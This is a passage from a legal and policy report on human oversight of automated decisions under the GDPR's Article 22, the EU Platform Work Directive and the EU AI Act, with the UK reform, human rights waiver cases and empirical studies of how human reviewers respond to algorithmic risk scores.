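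The Directive also addresses some of the weaknesses that the Amsterdam case exposed. Companies must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, who have the training and authority to override the software. Companies may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. A company that suspends or closes a worker's account must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review and must receive an answer within two weeks.

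Companies must also evaluate how their automated systems affect workers at least every two years, with the participation of workers' representatives. This gives drivers a collective way to question a system before it harms any individual driver. A human decision-maker can still approve whatever the software recommends, and the requirement that "a human being" decide does not specify how carefully that person must consider the case. Regulators and courts will probably have to ask the same questions about symbolic review as the Amsterdam judges did.

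Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and IO+ reported in August that they were still doing so. A directive generally cannot be enforced directly against a private company, so if a country misses the deadline, a driver there could still rely on Article 22 but could not normally sue Uber for breaking the Directive.

### Six years for a human decision

The fine came too late to change the conduct it punished. Uber says it abandoned the practices years ago, according to IO+, and the Dutch authority's findings end in 2022. The investigation and the Amsterdam litigation may have contributed to the change, but Uber could also have had other reasons. A driver whom the software wrongly deactivated in 2018 waited eight years for the decision and would still need to bring a claim for lost income.

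Other companies may respond more quickly, since they now know that suspending workers without human review can cost hundreds of millions of euros. How strongly this affects them will depend on the appeal. Sterling notes that courts often reduce or overturn headline fines on technology companies after years of proceedings, and Uber is still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. A company that expects a long delay and a smaller fine has less reason to hire reviewers now.

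Because of the case, a person at Uber again decides whether a driver loses their account. This is a small but valuable check on the company, because that person can refuse to dismiss the driver. The rest of the system is largely unchanged. Software can continue to distribute work and set pay for drivers who don't face deactivation, until a court rules on WIE International's claim or national laws give drivers more influence.

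## Waiver by consent and contract, and the attempts to widen it

Outside platform work, a company can often let software decide alone without breaking Article 22, either by getting the person's consent or by showing that the decision is necessary for a contract with them. In both cases the person in effect waives the article's protection, though people who sign a contract may never notice that they have done so. The value of Article 22 depends on how easily a company can obtain this waiver and what protections the person keeps afterwards.

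### What a click gives up

Suppose Maria applies for a €5,000 loan on a lender's website. The lender must tell her beforehand that software alone will decide, and how the software works. The form has an unticked box beside a statement that she agrees to an automated decision. She ticks it, and a few seconds later the lender refuses the loan.

By ticking the box, Maria gave up having a person make the initial decision. Under Article 22(3), she can still contest the refusal and have a person review it. She might send payslips from a job she started last month, which the software did not take into account. Under the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, which the EU's data protection regulators issued in 2018, the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. Maria can also demand an explanation under the rule the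 CJEU set out in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

Maria's consent lifts the prohibition in paragraph 1, but it also triggers the lender's duties under paragraph 3. The lender could not escape these duties by adding a waiver of human review to the consent form. Ticking the same box also does not cover the use of sensitive data, such as data about her health. She can withdraw her consent at any time, but withdrawal only affects what the lender does next, so the refusal stands until she contests it.

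When loan applicants click to consent to an automated decision, human review happens after the decision instead of before it, and only for those who ask. If a thousand people apply and twenty request a review, the lender needs only enough staff to review twenty cases.

Consumer credit law will soon give borrowers like Maria firmer protection. From 20 November 2026, member states' rules under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive must entitle borrowers to an explanation and a human review whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if a person also took part. Member states must also ensure that consumers cannot waive their rights under these rules. But like paragraph 3, the Directive provides for a review on request and does not require a human to make the first decision.

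### When consent counts

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and Article 22 also requires it to be explicit. The European Data Protection Board takes "explicit" to mean an express statement, such as a signed document, an email or a clearly worded statement with a box to tick. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent of any kind.

Whether Maria's consent was free depends mostly on what would have happened if she had left the box empty. She had a real choice if the lender would have sent her application to an employee, who would have answered within three days. If the lender turns away everyone who does not tick the box, she could only agree or look for another lender. The GDPR requires courts to take particular account of whether a company makes a contract conditional on consent to processing that the contract does not need.

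It is less clear how much worse the human route is allowed to be. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (Case C-252/21, July 2023), the CJEU considered whether Facebook's users had freely consented to the company's use of data about their activity elsewhere on the internet. It held that users must be able to refuse data processing that the contract does not require without having to give up the service altogether. Meta therefore had to offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". A lender might infer that it can charge for a human decision. That would be troubling, because the poorest applicants would have the strongest reason to accept an automated decision. A court could well decide that such a fee was not appropriate.

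The CJEU treated Meta's dominant position as an important factor in whether consent was valid, though not a decisive one, and required the company to prove that consent was free. Recital 43 of the GDPR similarly discourages relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance, particularly if the controller is a public authority. The Board is also sceptical of consent at work, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. A benefits office, an employer or a platform like Uber that supplies someone's whole income would therefore struggle to use the consent exception, which works best for companies whose customers can easily go elsewhere.

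Even a free choice may be poorly informed. The GDPR does not expressly require the lender to say how often its software wrongly refuses people, which is probably what Maria would most want to know before agreeing.

### What a contract makes necessary

The contract exception doesn't require Maria to tick a consent box. If it applies, her application is enough, and she has no consent to withdraw. She still has the safeguards in paragraph 3.

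The exception covers decisions that are "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract, which could mean either that the decision must be necessary or that automating it must be. A lender has to decide on Maria's application before it can lend to her, but it may not need software to make that decision alone. The exception covers almost every contract if the lender only has to show that it needs a decision, but very little if it has to show that it needs the automation, because bank employees were approving loans long before there were computers.

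In their guidelines, the regulators apply a slightly less strict test to the automation. A company must show that no other effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. But the regulators accept that routine human involvement can be impractical when there is too much data. In their example, a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may need software to remove the irrelevant ones. Scale can therefore justify automation, but the regulators do not specify how many applications are enough.

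The CJEU's test in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* is stricter. Meta had argued that it needed to process users' data to perform its contract with them, partly to show them personalised content. The Court replied that processing must be "objectively indispensable" to the purpose of the contract. Being useful or mentioned in the contract is not enough, and there must be no workable, less intrusive alternative. The Court doubted that personalisation met this test, since Meta could offer users an equivalent service without it. In January 2025, in a case brought by the French association Mousse, the CJEU applied the same test to train tickets. It found that a railway company did not need to know whether a customer was "Monsieur" or "Madame" when it could use a neutral greeting.

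These cases concerned the GDPR's general rules on when a company may process data, so applying them to Article 22 is an inference. The inference is fairly safe, because Article 22 also uses the word "necessary" and courts normally read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. Maria's lender would probably fail this test, because an employee could decide her application the next day. The lender's best argument would be that it sells instant loans, so speed is part of what she is buying. But if that succeeded, any company could make automation necessary by advertising a fast answer.

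A credit agency has a further difficulty because it usually has no contract with the applicant. But Article 22 refers to a contract between the data subject and "a data controller", so the agency may be able to rely on the applicant's contract with the bank. The SCHUFA judgment did not settle this point.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to settle the meaning of "necessary" in favour of companies. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data and cybersecurity laws, would have replaced the first two paragraphs of Article 22 with a text allowing solely automated decisions "only where" one of the article's three existing exceptions applied. The new text added that the contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

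The recital to this clause explained that a company could use software alone even if a human could make the same decision. It also said that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one. A lender would therefore have to compare its software with other software, but not with a loan officer. The proposal kept the safeguards in paragraph 3, so Maria could still have asked for a review.

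The Commission's main argument was legal certainty, which has some merit. A literal reading of the requirement that automation be necessary nearly abolishes the contract exception, because people could decide on almost any contract themselves. The legislators presumably meant the exception to cover something, and the regulators' own recruitment example departs from the literal reading. A list of permitted cases would also be easier for companies to follow than a "right" that the CJEU has interpreted as a prohibition.

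The other argument is cost. On a €200 purchase in instalments, an employee's time could easily cost more than the lender earns, so a strict rule might end some small loans. Applicants also benefit from a quick answer. However, the Commission did not support its proposal with an impact assessment, which would have examined such effects. The Council of the EU's June 2026 note, *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679, (EU) 2018/1724, (EU) 2018/1725* (2026), records that many member states repeatedly complained about the lack of one, especially with regard to the GDPR.

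European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society organisations, opposed the change in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), arguing that it would shift Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new list alone would have changed less than this suggests, because the words "only where" would still have forbidden everything not on the list. It might have affected borderline cases, since a court that reads exceptions narrowly has less reason to read a list of permitted cases that way.

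The clause on contracts was a much larger change. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, warns that necessity could depend on how a company designs its service, so that automation becomes lawful because the business model relies on it. This seems right. A lender would strengthen its legal case by dismissing its loan officers and promising an answer within a minute. Under the CJEU's test in the Meta case, the lender would instead have to explain why it could not have kept its loan officers.

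### Where the proposal stands

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament must both agree before the proposal becomes law. On 20 February, Cyprus, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a first compromise on the GDPR, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that this draft dropped the Commission's plan on fully automated decisions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) likewise found that the change to the structure of Article 22 appeared to have gone, and welcomed this.

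Business groups kept trying to change the provision. In June, a position paper on the website of the Czech industry confederation, SPCR (2026), still listed Article 22 among its concerns about the Council's text, citing the growing use of AI in decisions. The presidency did not give way, holding that simplification should not revise the GDPR's core principles. In the same month, Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed seventeen ways in which the compromise would simplify data protection and cookie rules, none of which concerned Article 22.

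The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, another netzpolitik.org article, describes easier use of personal data for training AI but mentions no change to automated decisions. The Council's position therefore very probably leaves the current Article 22 unchanged. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany wanted more protection for trade secrets and more relief for small companies, rather than stricter privacy law.

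Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027. Its members have tabled over 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb. Negotiations between the two institutions can begin only after Parliament has agreed its position, which is too late for the agreement EU leaders had wanted by the end of 2026. The clause on contracts could still return in Parliament's position or during those negotiations.

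It could also return in a later reform. The Commission is carrying out a "fitness check" of EU digital law and has hinted that this could lead to a larger revision of data protection law. Part of the Council's objection was that major changes did not belong in a simplification package, which would not be a reason to oppose them in a full revision of the GDPR.

### The United Kingdom's reform

The United Kingdom has gone further than the Commission proposed. It kept the GDPR in domestic law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026. A company may now make most solely automated decisions without relying on consent, contract or a specific law, if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and offers safeguards.

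If Maria lived in Leeds, her lender could rely on its legitimate interests to let software decide. It would have to inform her about the decision and offer much the same safeguards as paragraph 3, so after a refusal her position would be similar to an EU borrower's. The difference is that the lender could automate the decision without getting her agreement or showing that automation was necessary.

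The Act still prohibits companies from making significant decisions by software alone when the decisions are based even partly on sensitive data, with two exceptions. The first applies if the person has explicitly consented. The second applies if the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there is also a substantial public interest. The Act also prohibits solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of purposes, such as preventing crime, for which a company does not have to weigh its interests against the individual's.

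Article 22A improves on the EU's wording in one respect, by treating a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". It also requires companies to consider how far they reached the decision through profiling. Companies therefore cannot avoid the rules with a token signature, a point that EU law leaves to guidelines and courts.

However, Article 22D allows a minister to specify by regulations what counts as meaningful human involvement. The minister could declare, for example, that a brief check by an employee is enough for a certain kind of decision. Those decisions would then no longer count as solely automated, so the people affected would lose the safeguards too. Both Houses of Parliament must approve such regulations but normally cannot amend them. The minister may also use regulations to specify which effects count as significant or to require additional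 safeguards.

Supporters of the reform can argue that it removes a formality. If most people tick the consent box without reading the statement beside it, they lose little when the box is abolished, and they keep the review. This argument is fairly convincing for loans but weaker for work and public services, where EU law makes consent hard to use. An EU benefits agency that wants software to decide claims alone will usually need a law that authorises this and sets safeguards, so elected representatives have to consider it. A British agency still needs a legal basis for its task, but Parliament no longer has to authorise the automation separately.

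The European Commission nevertheless concluded in December 2025 that British data protection remained essentially equivalent to the EU's, and renewed the arrangement that lets personal data flow freely to the United Kingdom. It evidently does not consider a general ban on solely automated decisions necessary for equivalence.

### Waiver in human rights law

Human rights lawyers distinguish between giving up a right and choosing not to exercise it. The holder of an inalienable right cannot sell it or permanently give it away, but may decline to use it on a particular occasion. For example, a defendant can stay away from a hearing without losing the right to a fair trial in future. Maria's consent fits this pattern, because it covers one purpose and she can withdraw it. The contract exception is harder to describe as a choice, because she may not know she has made one.

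In *Sejdovic v Italy* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights held that people may, of their own free will, waive the fair trial guarantees in the European Convention on Human Rights. But the waiver must be unequivocal, come with minimum safeguards that match its importance, and not "run counter to any important public interest".

The Court also considers the pressure on the person who agrees. In *Deweer v Belgium* (1980), the authorities ordered a butcher accused of overcharging for pork to close his shop until he either paid a settlement of 10,000 Belgian francs or faced judgment. He paid, giving up his trial, and the Court found that this constraint had tainted his waiver. It reached a similar conclusion in *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018) about a speed skater who had accepted compulsory arbitration because she could not otherwise compete professionally. That reasoning would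 help a worker whose livelihood depends on accepting automated management, but would not help Maria much if other lenders would consider her.

The public-interest limit can defeat even a free and informed waiver. In *D.H. and Others v Czech Republic* (2007), Roma children had been placed in special schools for pupils with learning disabilities, and the government pointed out that their parents had consented. The Court doubted that the parents had understood what they were agreeing to, but added that even proper consent would have made no difference, because nobody can waive the right not to suffer racial discrimination.

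This principle could apply to credit scoring. If a state-owned bank used software that disadvantaged Roma applicants, their consent to an automated decision would not excuse the discrimination. If the bank were private, the applicants would have to argue that the state had failed to protect them, because the Convention binds states. In either case, the Court would be protecting them from discrimination, which a loan officer could also commit. Its judgment need not require a human to make the lending decision.

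Using the limit to protect human decisions as such would be much harder. The Convention contains no right to a human decision, so an applicant would have to derive one from another right, such as the right to private life or a fair trial, and then show that keeping people in charge of such decisions is an important public interest. One argument for this is that a person's waiver can harm others who never agreed to it. But the Court judges individual complaints, and a single automated loan decision does little harm to anyone else. The Court also considers what European states generally accept, and both EU and British law let people consent to automated decisions.

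The argument is stronger when software would exercise public power. In *Pfeifer and Plankl v Austria* (1992), a defendant had agreed to be tried by two judges who were legally disqualified because they had investigated his case. The Court found a violation despite his agreement, and said the right to a lawfully composed court is too important to depend on the parties alone. A defendant who agreed to let software pass sentence would raise a more serious version of the same problem.

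Legislatures have more freedom than the Strasbourg court to refuse a waiver. In 1995, France's highest administrative court upheld a mayor's ban on "dwarf tossing", although Manuel Wackenheim, who earned his living by being thrown, wanted to continue. The court treated respect for human dignity as part of public order, which an individual's consent could not override. Wackenheim complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which found in 2002 that the ban did not discriminate against him. People often defend the right to a human decision on grounds of dignity too, because a solely automated decision treats a person as a set of data. A parliament that accepted this reasoning could probably require a human decision even for people who would prefer a quick answer from software, but the Strasbourg court has not required any state to do so.

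## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that count as high-risk, and the people affected cannot waive this requirement. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can supervise it. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, must appoint people to supervise it. However, the Act does not generally require a person to make the decision.

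### Which systems are high-risk

Under *Article 6* of the Act (European Commission online edition, including the July 2026 amendments), an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to check that product before sale. It may also have a use listed as sensitive in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

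Several entries in Annex III concern public power. One covers systems that authorities use to assess who is entitled to essential benefits, and to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Others cover police systems that assess, for example, the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will commit a crime, and migration systems that assess the risk a traveller poses or help officials examine asylum and visa applications.

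The entry on courts covers systems that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply the law to a case. The entry on elections covers systems meant to influence the result or how people vote. Springlex's text of the elections entry excludes tools that voters never encounter directly, such as software for campaign logistics.

Annex III does not list a ministry's use of AI to draft a bill, plan a budget or choose which hospitals to close. These uses matter a good deal for collective human control, and Article 22 of the GDPR generally does not cover them either. The Commission can add uses within the areas the Annex already covers. These include democratic processes, so it could perhaps add the drafting of bills, but it would first have to show that this use threatens health, safety or fundamental rights as much as the uses already listed.

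Some software also falls outside the AI Act because it is not an AI system. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* warns that the Act does not cover every automated decision-making system. For example, it may not cover a program that rejects benefit claims using only fixed rules written by officials. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to such a program, because it covers automated processing of any kind.

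For judges, the Act's preamble goes beyond oversight. According to Recital 61, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret the Act but creates no rule, and no article repeats this sentence. The European Commission's draft guidance lists software that drafts judgments as a high-risk use, so courts may use it if it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act does not specify how much of the reasoning a judge must do personally.

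### Leaving the high-risk category

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system as not high-risk, even though Annex III lists its use, if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. One reason might be that the system does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The provider can rely on this exemption if the system fits at least one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
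- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, for instance to find an official who departs from usual practice, but does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents in a file.

The fourth description resembles SCHUFA's argument that its scores only prepared the banks' decisions. But a system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption, so an AI system that produces credit scores can't use it.

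The exemption's weak point is that providers decide whether their own products qualify. Before selling a system, they must document their assessment, which regulators can ask to see, and they must register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the registration requirement but reduced the information that providers must enter. If a provider wrongly claims the exemption, its customers may never learn that they have oversight duties.

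The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) appeared in May, and the consultation ran until 23 June, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026). In the Commission's guidance on benefits, software that only chooses which office or official should assess a claim falls outside Annex III because it does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. This distinction could be hard to apply in practice, because software that sends certain claims to a fraud team when the claimants look suspicious is arguably evaluating them.

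### A benefits agency and its risk score

Suppose a city agency that pays housing benefit buys an AI system from a software company. The system scores each claimant from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be ineligible, and the agency suspends payments when the score is above 80. The European Commission's *Essential Services* treats systems that determine whether an authority should grant, reduce or revoke benefits as high-risk. Because this system profiles claimants, the company can't claim the exemption.

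The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the software company, as the provider, to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The company must enable the agency's officials to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret scores correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system safely. For example, the screen might show which facts raised a score and warn the official when a claim is unlike those in the test data. The company can build such measures into the system or specify measures for the agency to carry out.

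As the deployer, the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support under Article 26 of the AI Act. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the agency has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the company and the regulator. As a public authority, it must also register its use of the system.

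The agency must tell claimants that it is using the system on them, even if the score only assists an official. This is a useful addition to Article 22, since people who don't know about a score are unlikely to question it.

Article 26 does not specify how many officials the agency needs or how long they should spend on a case. "Support" could be read to include enough time, but the article also lets the agency organise its own resources. The agency could therefore appoint one well-trained official to oversee 50,000 scores and argue that it had complied, and the regulator would have to reply that nobody can effectively oversee that many.

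Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch between the Act's division of duties and the causes of automation bias. Only the provider has to enable awareness of the bias, although its causes include the overseers' motivation and how their organisation works. A provider that puts a warning on the screen still cannot change, for example, a manager's target of 200 files a day. They also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that an official relied too much on a score usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been. They suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly finds that it is difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system well enough.

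Before using the system, the agency must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* explains that Article 27 requires this of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The agency has to describe how it will use the score, whom this might harm and how human oversight will work. The assessment must take place before any claimant has lost money, and it covers everyone the system might affect. However, Article 27 does not expressly forbid the agency to go ahead if the assessment finds serious risks. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the article sets only a minimum, so member states could require stricter scrutiny of their own public bodies.

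After the agency suspends a payment, the claimant can use Article 86 to request an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of" the output of almost any system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

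AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the right in Article 86 to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains a similar one. That is true of solely automated decisions, since Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the right. But it should help when an official considered the score along with other evidence. Claimants in the German credit cases had difficulty showing that a score had been decisive, which the wording of Article 86 does not seem to require.

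Article 86 gives the claimant a right to an explanation but no right to have a person reconsider the case. A claimant who wants reconsideration must rely on Article 22 of the GDPR or an appeal under national law. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* points out that the Act does not directly address human review of administrative decisions or the legal basis an authority needs to automate them.

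### Two people for a face match

The Act has stricter rules for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera with a database. Under Article 14, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to arrest or deportation.

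Article 26 restricts how police use an AI system to search recorded footage for a suspect. They generally need authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to judicial review. They also may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. This second rule is the Act's closest equivalent to Article 22 of the GDPR, but it has no exception for consent or contract.

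### When the duties begin

Most of the duties on the benefits agency and its supplier do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III. For systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The amending law is separate from the proposal to change Article 22, which is still under negotiation.

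If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The city agency could therefore install its risk score in November 2027 and use it for more than two and a half years before the oversight duties applied. A private bank with an unchanged credit scoring system has no final deadline. This gives organisations an incentive to buy early and avoid significant design changes, which is odd for a law meant to improve safety.

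It is unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. The amending law postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally applies from 2 August 2026. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), an Austrian government guide for consumers, gave that date before the amendment. But the right covers only decisions involving a "high-risk AI system", and the rules that define this category don't apply until December 2027. A claimant could argue that the legislators deliberately left Article 86 out of the postponement. The agency using the system probably has the better argument, because the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act apart from its prohibitions.

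Those prohibitions have applied since February 2025. One forbids using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Since August 2026, the Act has also required some transparency measures, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that the delay does not affect these rules. But a claimant whose housing benefit stops today because of a risk score must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

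### A duty on the agency and a right of the claimant

Once the oversight duties apply, they will cover even people who have waived the protection of Article 22. If a borrower ticks a box to accept an automated decision, the lender will still have to supervise its high-risk system. The lender will have this duty whether or not the borrower knows about the system or objects to it.

However, the borrower can't demand this oversight in their own case. They can complain to the authority that enforces the Act, but the authority decides what to investigate. On the other hand, the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15* notes that any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain. A trade union or a tenants' association could report the benefits agency without a claimant's authorisation. Under the GDPR, it could do so only if national law allowed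 it.

Under the AI Act, the agency's software may suspend payments by itself as long as competent officials supervise it, but Article 22 of the GDPR forbids this unless one of its exceptions applies. Having an official approve each suspension might satisfy Article 22 if the official really considers the case, but the agency would still need to supervise the system under the AI Act.

### Deciding and supervising

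Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person who decides from one who supervises by asking whether the process would produce a decision if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is a "gate". If the process would continue but the person could stop or change it, the person is a "switch".

Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a gate, meaning that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. In their view, Article 14 of the AI Act requires a switch, meaning that a person can stop a decision that would otherwise take effect, along with the preparation and ability to use it effectively. At a benefits agency, an official who must approve each suspension is a gate, while an official who has 24 hours to object before the software suspends payments automatically is a switch. The two arrangements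 can look almost identical on a screen, but if the official is ill, nobody loses their benefit that day under the first, while everyone with a high score does under the second.

The power to stop a system may nevertheless protect claimants better than a requirement that an official approve each decision. An official can meet that requirement by approving every suspension without reading it, whereas a good supervisor compares many cases. Suppose the system mistakes the irregular income of seasonal workers for undeclared earnings. An official who sees one file at a time might never notice, but a supervisor with the logs could find the pattern, stop the system and have the agency reopen every affected case, including those of claimants who never complained. Supervision can also work when software acts too quickly for anyone to approve each step, because people can set limits in advance and revise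 them as they see the results.

The reply is that if the supervisor is overworked, badly trained or inattentive, the system goes on suspending payments and nobody outside the agency can tell. People who supervise software are also subject to automation bias, just like those who sign its decisions. An agency that needs only three supervisors can also dismiss most of its caseworkers. If those three walked out over an unjust policy, the suspensions would continue, whereas caseworkers who had to approve each suspension could stop the policy by refusing.

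Supervision probably protects better against systematic errors than requiring officials' approval does, provided the supervisors have time to look for them. The approval requirement is more valuable for collective human control, but only if the officials really consider refusing.

The agency could have one group of officials decide individual cases and another supervise the system. Baum and Laux warn that giving one person both jobs creates a problem that the organisation must address in how it assigns work. For example, a caseworker who has approved 300 suspensions has an obvious reason to avoid finding that the scores behind them were wrong. The AI Act does not expressly require the agency to separate the two jobs.

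## Whether human reviewers change the outcome

Article 22, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive all assume that involving a person changes the decision. But the person may approve the software's mistakes, or overrule it when it is right.

Official records contain examples of human reviewers disregarding an algorithm's advice and of reviewers trusting it too much. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. The scoring tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports that the share judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct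 three times as often as they actually were.

Kentucky's judges clearly changed outcomes. It is harder to tell whether they improved them, because when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released.

### Experiments with pretrial risk scores

Green and Chen avoided this problem by using past cases in which judges had released the defendant, so the outcome was on record. They used data on 47,141 American defendants to build a model that predicted whether someone would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The model used the defendant's age, type of offence, and previous arrests, convictions and missed court dates, and was about as accurate as the tools American courts used.

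They then recruited 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the risk, from 0% to 100%, that each would break the terms of release. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's prediction. Participants earned more for accurate predictions. The reward for each was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 otherwise. Predicting 50% for a defendant who kept to the terms therefore earned 0.75 of the maximum.

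People who saw the model's prediction were less accurate than the model alone. The more confident participants tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

To measure the model's influence, Green and Chen compared participants' average predictions for the same defendant with and without the score. If participants predicted 30% unaided and 40% after seeing a score of 50%, they had moved halfway to the score. Participants could see the defendant's race, which the model did not use. When the score was higher than their own estimate, it influenced them 25.9% more if the defendant was Black. They were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score for Black defendants.

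Later in 2019, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* repeated the exercise with loan applications as well as defendants, and varied how people saw the scores. Almost every variation made people more accurate than they were unaided, but none led them to rely on the model more when it was accurate and less when it was not. Racial bias persisted throughout. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) also found that scores influenced people unequally by race, but it did not find the unequal departures, so the 36.4% figure is less secure than the finding about influence.

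These participants were not judges, and half of them finished the task in 12 minutes or less, which leaves under half a minute per defendant. More importantly, the profiles contained only the facts the model had used, plus race and gender. The participants could weigh those facts differently, but they had no relevant information beyond what the model had used. An official who has met the claimant or read the whole file is in a better position.

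### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Some restrict solely automated decisions, others require that officials keep their discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" oversight. He argues that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies rely on, and that the promise of checking makes it easier for agencies to adopt bad software.

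His evidence also covers the usual remedies, such as letting officials overrule an algorithm or giving them explanations of its recommendations. Officials who can overrule an algorithm often do so badly. American judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and several studies found them harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same score. Explanations don't reliably help either. In some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the model worked.

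This is strong evidence that human review is unreliable, but it doesn't show that review always fails. Green himself cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

### A trial in child protection

A large trial in a Colorado county tested a similar tool. When someone there reports suspected abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers usually meets the next weekday morning to decide whether to send an investigator. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave the teams access to a risk score for randomly chosen families. The trial lasted 17 months and covered 4,681 children and about 170 workers.

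The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The predicted chance was under 0.5% at a score of 1 and 48% at a score of 20. The tool relied mainly on the household's past contact with child protection and used no information about the new allegation. The team heard the allegation first, and then one member looked up the score. The teams did not have to use the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

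Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries afterward. They also did better on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. The improvement was about a ninth of the gap between children the agency placed in foster care and those it did not.

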